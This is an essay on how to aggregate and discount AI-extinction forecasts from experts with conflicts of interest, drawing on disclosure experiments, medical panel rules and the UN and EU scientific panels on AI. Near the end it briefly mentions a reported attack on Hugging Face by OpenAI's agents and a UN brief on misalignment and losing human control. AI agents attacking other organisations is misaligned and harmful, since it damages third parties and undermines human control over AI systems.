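Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions, known as seed questions, regardless of employer. Calleo (2026) describes the procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. A calibration score measures how well the true answers match these probabilities. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or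 zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

The calibration score is strict. On 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have one answer below the range, one above it, and nine within it on each side of the middle value, for a score of 1. An expert with three answers below the range, three above it, and the rest evenly split scores about 0.10. With five below and five above, the score is about 0.0001, and the expert has practically no influence.

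The method works best when the seed questions closely resemble the real one. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future ones. There are no equivalent seed questions for extinction from AI, because humanity has never gone extinct. Questions about AI progress can test some relevant knowledge, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their concern about extinction.

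The outcomes of questions about AI progress also tend to share a cause. If models improve faster than everyone expected, a well-calibrated expert will get many answers wrong at once and look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

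Some of the evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that a comparison of the method with simple averaging judged the results by the method's own scoring formula on the same questions used to set the weights. Doing well on that test doesn't show that the weights would improve answers to new questions.

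The bias-information-noise model would come closest to measuring what an employer does to forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the model's three parts with a game in which forecasters predict whether two coin tosses will both land heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and that variation reflects information. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

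Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament, comparing groups that had answered between 87 and 191 of the same questions. They estimated that eliminating noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error by about half, and eliminating bias by about a quarter. They didn't study employers, but if lab staff and academics both answered enough questions, the same method could show whether the lab staff had more information, more bias or both.

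Extinction is a single event, and the team calls separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". The 38 questions scored from the 2022 tournament are too few to measure bias, and many are not about AI. Even with enough questions about AI progress, a bias measured on them might not carry over to forecasts of extinction. An employee might forecast test scores accurately and still understate the danger, because the employer has little to lose from accuracy about test scores.

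Medians and trimmed means are much easier to use. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging. Both methods limit the effect of a few extreme answers. If the lab in the example changed its 2% to one in a million, the median of the three groups would still be 5%.

Medians, log-odds averages and trimming do not protect against a panel with too many people from one side. Suppose a panel has five advocates who say 20%, two academics who say 5% and two lab employees who say 2%. The median is 20%. The log-odds average is 9.2%, and trimming the highest and lowest answers raises it to 10.1%, because that removes half of the lab employees but only a fifth of the advocates. An aggregator who takes the median within each group, and then the median of the three results, gets 5% regardless of how many people each group has on the panel.

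## Anticipating how disclosure and discounting go wrong

Discounting experts' estimates to correct for bias relies on the experts giving the same estimates after they learn of the discount, and on people discounting by a sensible amount. But in experiments on advice, some advisers exaggerated more once listeners knew about the advisers' conflicts of interest, and listeners often corrected too little or too much.

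### Advisers exaggerated more after a warning

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment, described in Cain's doctoral dissertation, in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. The team randomly assigned 147 undergraduates to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value.

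Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high. Half of the estimators paired with the second group saw a note in large type explaining this incentive, and the other half knew nothing about it.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
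|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by about $7 over what they privately believed when their conflict of interest was disclosed, compared with about $3 when it wasn't. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, while the advice rose by $4.

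The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate the jars. Individual guesses were still further from the truth than without disclosure. In a second experiment, 261 people judged house prices, which they could estimate better, and kept the same partner for several rounds. Listeners discounted conflicted advice significantly more after disclosure, but disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

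Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about exaggerating because the listener has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can make advice more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such studies. Disclosure helped when advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the range containing the true value,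 and many of those with an undisclosed conflict recommended a figure outside it. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed their own advice.

Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection fits extinction estimates well, because nobody can prove that an expert who said 50% really believed 10%. Fear of exposure might keep forecasts of AI progress honest, since events will test them within a few years. But even reputation may not be enough. Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they warn in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

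### Why an expert who expects a discount exaggerates

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk between a speaker and a listener who both know their interests differ, and found that the listener can rely on the advice more when those interests are closer.

Suppose the severity of a danger can be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the true value and wants the listener to believe a figure one point higher. If the listener takes the expert at their word, the expert will add a point. A listener who realises this will subtract a point, so the expert will add two, and so on. The expert therefore cannot credibly report an exact number.

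A biased expert can still be believed if the message is vague enough. Suppose danger is rated from 0 to 10, and the expert wants the listener to believe it is one point higher than it is. If the expert says only "below 3" or "above 3", the listener will guess the middle of the range, 1.5 or 6.5. When the danger is exactly 3, the expert wants the listener to believe 4, which is equally far from both guesses. When the danger is lower than 3, the expert does better by saying "below 3", and when it is higher, by saying "above 3", so the expert has no reason to lie. An expert who wants to shift the listener by only half a point can credibly use three categories. If the expert wants a shift of 2.5 points or more, nothing they say is informative.

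A policymaker who suspects that experts shade their estimates can therefore still learn from whether an expert calls the risk serious or negligible, but should pay little attention to the difference between 10% and 15%. The model may be too pessimistic about AI experts because it assumes speakers are purely selfish. Most scientists also care about telling the truth and how colleagues see them.

When experts exaggerate to offset a discount and listeners respond by discounting more, listeners give honest experts' estimates too little weight. Suppose an expert at a safety group believes the risk is 20% and knows that listeners halve the odds of any estimate from such a group. The expert has to say 33% for listeners to end up at 20%. If listeners notice the exaggeration and start dividing the odds by four, the expert has to say 50%. A colleague who also believes 20% and keeps saying so will now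 leave listeners at about 6%.

Some people who find the case for AI risk persuasive still discount the most worried experts' estimates because they distrust those experts' social circle. One person who does this, and ends up near 5%, pointed out that discounting probably rewards the experts for giving more extreme numbers. Another replied that the incentive could exist but they didn't see anyone acting on it. The same incentive applies to people who play down the risk. A chip company's chief executive who expects his estimate to be discounted has a reason to say there is no danger when he privately thinks there is a little.

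An aggregator can remove much of the incentive to exaggerate by taking the median estimate, because an expert who is already above the median can't raise it by giving a higher number.

### Correcting too little and too much

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know someone chose it to mislead them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears that an expert puts the risk of extinction at 99.5%, and thinks this absurd, may still end up with a higher estimate than if they had never heard it.

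In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the listeners' half of the coin-jar experiment online. Participants saw photographs of jars and received advice based on the average suggestions from 2005. The errors below are distances from unbiased advisers' private estimates.

| Advice | What listeners learned about the adviser | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $9.76 |
| Unbiased | The adviser gains from accuracy | $3.56 |
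| Unbiased | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Unbiased | The adviser gains from high guesses | $4.77 |
| Biased | Nothing | $4.85 |
| More biased, as after disclosure | The adviser gains from high guesses | $6.49 |
| More biased, as after disclosure | The same, plus the average size of the bias | $6.95 |

The fourth row covers an adviser with a conflict of interest who gives honest advice anyway. Listeners who read the warning had errors $1.21 larger than those who were told that the adviser gained from accuracy. Robertson concludes that disclosure can drive people away from good advice. But listeners who were told nothing about the adviser's pay did almost as badly as those who read the warning. They seem to have been wary from the start, so most of the gap is probably due to the reassurance helping.

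Telling people the size of the bias didn't reliably help either. Listeners in the last row learned that advice like this was $7.68 too high on average. Some subtracted that amount, but others decided the advice was worthless and ignored it, which left them with their own poor guesses. The share who did at least as well as a typical listener with a trustworthy adviser rose from 11% to 21%, though chance could explain the rise. A forecast aggregator who applies a fixed formula will avoid this problem, but a minister who reads that "lab employees may understate the risk" has to decide what to do with the warning, and may throw out the estimate.

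In this experiment, even badly biased advice led to much smaller errors than no advice, so discarding it was the worst choice. Robertson points out that this result depends on how much more the advisers know than the listeners. Excluding advisers makes more sense when they are very biased and know little more than anyone else. Leaving out lab staff would therefore do more harm on questions about current safeguards than on questions about how governments would respond to a disaster.

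### When people follow advice they distrust

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games, A or B, which had different prizes. In an earlier test, 98% of people had preferred game A's prizes. Some advisers could win a prize only if their chooser picked game B, and most of these advisers recommended it. Choosers could see the full list of prizes and made their choice in front of the adviser.

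The share of choosers who took the worse game rose from 42% when advisers kept quiet about their interest to 76% when they disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, it rose from 30% to 75%. Choosers who received both a disclosure and a recommendation for game B trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

The pressure seems to come from the personal encounter. When choosers heard about the conflict from the adviser, 75% took the worse game, compared with 53% when they learned of it from the experimenters' written instructions. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation, whether the conflict was financial or nonfinancial.

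An analyst working from a spreadsheet of estimates should feel none of this pressure. An official might feel a lot of it when a lab's chief executive speaks frankly in a meeting about the company's interests and the official has to respond on the spot. So might a committee member who has to question a campaigner's estimate in the campaigner's presence.

Disclosing an affiliation can also increase trust, because people may take it as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that bloggers who disclosed a conflict could seem more expert and persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A hurried reader may therefore see "I work at Anthropic" only as a credential and miss the warning.

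### How doctors treat industry-funded trials

Doctors face a version of the AI forecaster's problem when they read a drug trial funded by the manufacturer. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that the summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder.

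The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones. But they found company-funded trials less credible than equally rigorous trials with public funding or no named funder, and they were less willing to act on the company-funded ones. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this held even for large, well-designed trials, which worried Kesselheim's team. They thought a trial's rigor should matter more than who funded it.

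Two later experiments didn't find this effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, had 354 French general practitioners each read a summary of a real company-funded trial. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in the conclusion was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts. Chance could explain both differences, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate the credibility of an invented drug trial. They rated it 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without.

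People may discount conflicted sources mainly when something reminds them to, which could explain the conflicting results. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the American doctors knew that the experiment was about funding, but the French and Dutch doctors didn't. The Dutch psychiatrists strongly agreed (8 out of 10 on average) that drug companies can influence results, but they didn't apply this belief to the trial in front of them. The experiments also differed in country, specialty and materials, so reminders may not be the explanation. If they are, an official might ignore an AI expert's employer one day and discount the expert's estimate heavily the next, after reading an article about conflicts of interest.

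The Dutch psychiatrists rated the trial less credible when the new drug beat the standard treatment (4.29) than when it didn't (5.10). They apparently thought the good result was too good to be true, whoever had paid for the trial. Someone who distrusts every extinction estimate above 10%, wherever the expert works, is doing much the same.

The American doctors may not have been wrong. The Incidental Economist notes that a summary can't show whether a company withheld data, buried an unfavorable trial or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than other funders, doctors have reason to trust their trials less even when the methods look equally good. But a list of scandals doesn't show how much more often companies do them, or that other funders' studies are free of bias. A discount is reasonable only for faults the reader can't see, because a doctor who marks down a trial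 for being too small, and then again because companies run small trials, penalizes the same fault twice.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' funding

AI researchers had a similar argument about the survey in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected a bias towards alarm because of this funding and the wording of the questions.

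Their most useful criticisms don't depend on who funded the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. A reader who accepts the 5% figure but gives such machines only a 60% chance of ever existing can correct for this by lowering the figure to about 3% and adding whatever risk they see from weaker AI.

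Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that more junior people were more likely to respond because they have less email to answer. Each of these criticisms would apply equally if Google had paid for the survey.

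The funding is a reason to look for such problems. Funders who think extinction is the most important question may support people who ask about it and who find certain wordings natural. But the funders didn't choose the researchers' answers. To show that the funding distorted the result, a critic would have to name a question that a neutral team would have worded differently and show that the new wording changes the answers.

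Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. She said she could perhaps denounce effective altruism, but the criticism was hard to head off if it was simply about who her team were. She pointed out that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against expecting extinction, and described her colleagues' beliefs as "more all over the place than people think". The team had also responded to complaints about earlier surveys by inviting more people from more conferences.

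Grace's essay is better evidence than her description of her colleagues, because anyone can read it and judge whether she treats the other side fairly. Neither shows that the survey questions were neutral. Critics who treat the funding as a refutation would also have to dismiss Mitchell, who works for an AI company and whose field competes with extinction research for attention. They would then lose a sound point about which conferences the survey covered.

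### Discounts that are one-sided or count twice

A user who discounts only the sources they disagree with can usually give a good reason each time. Hubinger's company profits from making AI sound powerful, MIRI needs donations, and AI Impacts took money from effective altruists. The pattern appears only when someone lists all the adjustments and finds that every one moves the answer towards what the user already believed. A user can test for this by asking whether they would still distrust Hubinger and trust Huang if Hubinger had put the risk at 0.1% and Huang had put it at 10%.

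Users can also correct for the same bias twice without noticing. Suppose an aggregator lowers safety researchers' 20% estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, to 13%, because worried people choose to work in safety. The aggregator then lowers it by another 0.5, to 8%, because donors prefer to fund worried people. If the donors' preference affects the estimates only through who gets hired, both corrections are for the same overrepresentation of worried people among safety researchers.

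Some experts have already discounted their own estimates. One person ended up near 5% after marking down the worried experts, and if others marked that 5% down again, the result would be lower than the evidence supports. An aggregator can avoid this by asking experts for two figures, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that accounts for other people's views and biases.

A fixed correction also works badly for people who speak against their own interests. Lowering every campaigner's estimate by 0.5 would turn a campaigner's 1% into 0.6%, even though a campaigner who says 1% is clearly not exaggerating to please donors.

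### Discouraging insiders from speaking

Lab employees who warn the public may lose money, friends or a career. They have less reason to risk those losses if they expect people to dismiss the warning as marketing, as many did with Hubinger's. An employee who thinks the risk is 5% may decide that speaking isn't worth it, while a colleague who thinks it is 80% speaks anyway. The public then hears only from the most extreme insiders. This seems to confirm that insiders exaggerate, so people discount the next warning more.

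This failure is hard to detect because people who stay silent leave no evidence. Two signs would be that employees give higher estimates in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and that they mostly speak out after leaving. Confidentiality rules could also explain both, so anyone using the estimates would need to ask employees why they had kept quiet.

Safety groups can lose reassuring voices in the same way. A researcher who comes to think the danger is small may annoy colleagues by saying so, and will gain little if outsiders ignore everything safety researchers say.

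### Whether a conviction is a conflict of interest

AI Impacts' critics were worried about its funders' beliefs rather than a profit motive. Medical researchers disagree about whether a belief can be a conflict of interest, and the answer determines whether a user should treat an advocate like a shareholder.

Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the study of passive-smoking reviews, and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that convictions should not be treated as conflicts of interest. Everyone has beliefs, experiences and intellectual commitments, and nobody can give them up the way they can sell shares. The evidence that company money biases research is also much better than the evidence that convictions do. If every interest counts as a conflict, financial ties start to look like just another point of view. Bero and Grundy would deal with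 convictions separately, for example by including people with different perspectives.

Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth replied in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018) that ambition, loyalty and ideology can distort judgment as badly as financial interests do, and often occur alongside them. They reject the argument that such interests can be ignored because they are common or hard to define. The Institute of Medicine's list of secondary interests is also broad enough to be consistent with this view.

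On Bero and Grundy's view, an Anthropic employee with shares has a conflict of interest, while an unpaid volunteer who campaigns against Anthropic has only an opinion. Most cases are less clear. MIRI's staff have strong convictions, but their salaries also depend on donors who are alarmed about AI. An Anthropic employee who has pledged shares to charity has a financial stake and moral reasons to care about the shares' value.

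Treating a belief about AI risk as a conflict of interest is also circular. If believing that AI is dangerous disqualifies someone from estimating the danger, every high estimate becomes a reason to ignore the person who gave it. The same rule would exclude firm skeptics, leaving only people with no view. Users can check whether someone owns shares without knowing that person's estimate, but they often learn what the person believes from the estimate itself.

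Other nonfinancial interests don't have this problem. A user can find out whether an expert has spent twenty years defending one position, turned down a high salary to work on AI safety, or would lose most of their friends by changing their mind. These facts don't depend on what the expert now says about the risk, so they can justify suspicion just as owning shares can. They apply equally to an advocate whose career depends on AI being dangerous and a professor whose reputation rests on dismissing the danger.

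## Choosing a procedure for panels, forecasts and grants

Procedures can limit the damage from a biased estimate even when nobody knows the size or direction of the bias. Medical organisations have used such procedures for decades, usually keeping experts with conflicts of interest involved but restricting what they may decide. Bodies that advise governments on AI have mostly relied on cruder rules, either barring company staff or asking members to disclose their interests.

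### How medicine keeps experts it doesn't fully trust

Medical journals rely on disclosure. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list payments, patents, shares and other ties, mostly from the past three years. Disclosure keeps nearly all the expertise, because nobody has to step aside. But readers must then decide how far to discount the work, and listeners in the coin-jar experiments did that badly.

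Guideline panels need stricter rules because doctors act on their recommendations. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine advised that nobody with a conflict of interest should chair such a panel, and that conflicted members should be a minority. Some panels also bar these members from voting but let them join the discussion. Keeping them out of the chair does little harm, since running a meeting and steering its agenda don't require the deepest technical knowledge. A voting ban does more harm, because the doctor who knows a drug best can explain a trial to the panel but can't vote against colleagues who misread it.

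Some bodies keep conflicted members out of the discussion too. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets standards for carbon credits, has such a rule for its expert panel, but it applies only to the matter in which the member has an interest (ICVCM, 2025). An AI panel could use the same rule to keep an Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's safeguards while still hearing that person on biological weapons. The rule would work less well for estimates of p(doom). Every lab and campaign group has an interest in that number, so recusal would exclude most of the people with relevant knowledge from the main question.

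Federal law generally bars members of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees from matters in which they have a financial interest. The agency can waive the rule if its need for a person's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes its reasons. In 2007 Congress told the agency to grant fewer waivers, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2012 after complaints that committees were struggling to find qualified members.

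A waiver requires officials to write down what they need from the expert and why nobody else can provide it. They could easily justify a waiver for Hubinger to advise on how well Anthropic monitors its models, but would struggle to justify one for advice on how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, because Anthropic's staff have no special knowledge of that.

| Procedure | What it limits | Expertise lost |
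|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | Little, unless experts refuse to serve because they want financial privacy |
| No conflicted chair | Control of the agenda and wording | Little |
| Recusal from the vote | Direct effect on the result | The expert's judgment, but not their information |
| Recusal from the discussion too | Persuasion of other members | Both, on that matter |
| Cap on conflicted members | Dominance by one interest | The knowledge of those who don't get a seat |
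| Balanced membership | A panel that leans one way | Some, if weaker candidates get seats for the sake of balance |
| Reporting by group | Averages that hide disagreement | None |
| Independent checks | Reliance on an insider's word | None, but they take money and time |

A cap on one kind of member can skew a panel's estimate if its designers don't consider who will fill the empty seats. Suppose a panel has five lab employees who put the risk at 2%, three academics who put it at 5% and two advocates who put it at 20%. Averaged in log-odds, their estimates give 4.3%. Replacing three lab employees to meet a cap raises the average to 5.6% if academics take their seats and to 8.7% if advocates do. A panel that limits company staff should therefore also limit people whose salaries depend on alarm about AI.

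### Who gets to see the declarations

International bodies differ in how much they tell the public about their experts' interests. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

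Publishing declarations lets outsiders spot ties that officials missed or thought harmless. It may also drive away a few experts who don't want their shareholdings made public. Confidential review avoids that, and people may disclose more to a committee than to the public. But everyone else then has to trust the committee.

Some secrecy is acceptable at the IPCC because outsiders can check much of its evidence. Climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, but researchers who study frontier AI often need a lab's permission. Nobody can check an extinction estimate against the outcome either, so an AI panel has a stronger reason to avoid secrecy.

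The IPCC's policy also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strongly held opinion. An expert who believes something but doesn't stand to gain from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing authors with a range of views. This is close to what Bero and Grundy recommend for medicine. Under the same approach, an AI panel could include both worried and skeptical members, but a paid campaigner would still have to declare the salary.

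### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for governments. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures and has no rule about recusal.

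It does allow no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. That stops one company from dominating but doesn't limit the industry's total share, since twenty companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. The Trump administration complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

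The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. One co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The other, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

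Oweke questions in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* whether the panel can stay free of the industry's influence when four of its 40 members work mainly for big US technology companies. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Institute of Medicine would allow a minority of a guideline panel's members to have conflicts of interest, and four out of 40 is well within that limit. But the limit also covers members with shares, grants or consulting fees, and nobody outside the UN can count those members without seeing their declarations.

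The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) describes its findings as a broad consensus, though no member is expected to endorse every point. It says members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise doesn't cover the main worry about company staff, who can usually tell what would suit their employer without instructions.

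Within days, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the report had not established the panel's independence. It named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. They said these omissions were "not evidence of capture". They also pointed out that the report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers. Removing every company employee from the panel would not end its reliance on that evidence.

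The team suspects that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of prominent panel members. But the team studies responsible AI and wants more attention to the harms of existing systems, so its complaint reflects its own interests too. The team did disclose that one of its members, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and its publisher disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network. Readers of the short article therefore learned more about the team's possible conflicts than the panel's report revealed about any of its 40 members.

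In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief on a specific topic, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies and on METR's investigation. It doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, but the panel members' affiliations could still affect which incidents they study and how they explain them.

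Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief's explanation in this case because they think it treats a company's failure to test its product safely as a mystery about the product. They argue that holding companies legally liable would be justified without settling the dispute over catastrophic risk. If they are right, a government could adopt liability rules without first deciding whose extinction estimate to believe.

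On September 25, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the British newspaper Byline Times exposed them.

Experts can acknowledge a conflict of interest without admitting bias. The panel had just published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents, which is hard to explain as a favour to the company's backers. But the UN had told the public that disclosure helped to keep the panel impartial, and the public learned about these ties from a newspaper. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels chosen by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of this kind can undermine a report however competent its authors are. If the UN had published the declarations in February,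 readers could have judged the ties before the panel wrote anything.

The Umeå team want the UN to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. They also want the panel to present competing scientific views instead of one broad consensus. Neither request would remove an expert. They direct the first to governments and the UN secretariat, but Oweke's account suggests the panel could act by itself, because the founding resolution let its leaders write their own rules of procedure. Governments decide the IPCC's rules of procedure.

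### The EU's ban and the International AI Safety Report

The EU has a separate scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who help enforce its AI Act and can alert regulators to serious risks from particular models. Article 10 of the panel's rules, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), bars experts from working for an AI provider at any point during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Experts must also declare their interests. The ban on employment would exclude the four members of the UN panel who work for big US technology companies.

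A ban on employees and contractors doesn't by itself exclude someone who has left a lab but kept shares in it, though that person would have to declare them. An earlier draft went further and said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group.

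ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues for strictness. It says AI companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel isn't objectively impartial, as happened in a recent pharmaceuticals case. This is a better reason for a ban in the EU than at the UN, whose panel makes no decisions that a company could contest. ICCL also says companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so officials cannot manage every conflict of interest. If so, a ban on employees would leave much of the industry's influence in place.

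The EU's ban is also one-sided, because it excludes a researcher on a lab's payroll but lets a campaigner whose salary depends on alarm about AI join after declaring that interest. Dropping lab researchers while keeping advocates raises the combined estimate, as in the earlier illustrative panel.

Under the ban, the EU panel loses the knowledge of people who currently work with unreleased models. Regulators can replace some of it, because the AI Act lets them demand documents from providers, including at the panel's request. But the experts have to know what to ask for. Anthropic's own staff overlooked the January 2026 break-in when they first searched their records, and an outsider requesting documents could easily have missed it too.

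The International AI Safety Report is arranged differently, mainly to limit pressure from governments. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say that more than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel includes representatives nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. According to the UK government's notice about the report, these representatives advise the chair. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

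An AI panel could treat labs the same way. Lab staff would comment on a draft in writing, the authors would decide what to change, and the panel would publish the comments. Insiders could still correct factual errors, so little expertise would be lost, and readers could see where the labs had asked for softer wording.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. If the two agree, an official should count them as somewhat less than two independent opinions, even though both involve many other people.

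### What forecast aggregators publish

The best-known forecasts of AI risk either pool all the experts or show each group separately, without adjusting any estimate for where the expert works. The Forecasting Research Institute reported separate medians for experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. Karger and colleagues did reweight their economists, but by experience and region. Forecasting platforms that weight individuals usually favor recent forecasts or people who have been accurate before.

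Aggregators have a good reason not to correct estimates for experts' employers. To do so, they would have to decide which group is unbiased, and they can't determine that from the data. If they publish each group's estimates separately, users can make that choice themselves, and aggregators don't have to discard anyone's knowledge.

Separate figures help only if the groups match the interests people worry about, which a broad "industry" category doesn't. But a category for frontier labs alone may contain so few people that readers could guess who gave which estimate. An aggregator could publish a group's figure only if it includes at least, say, ten people, and recruit more lab staff to reach that number.

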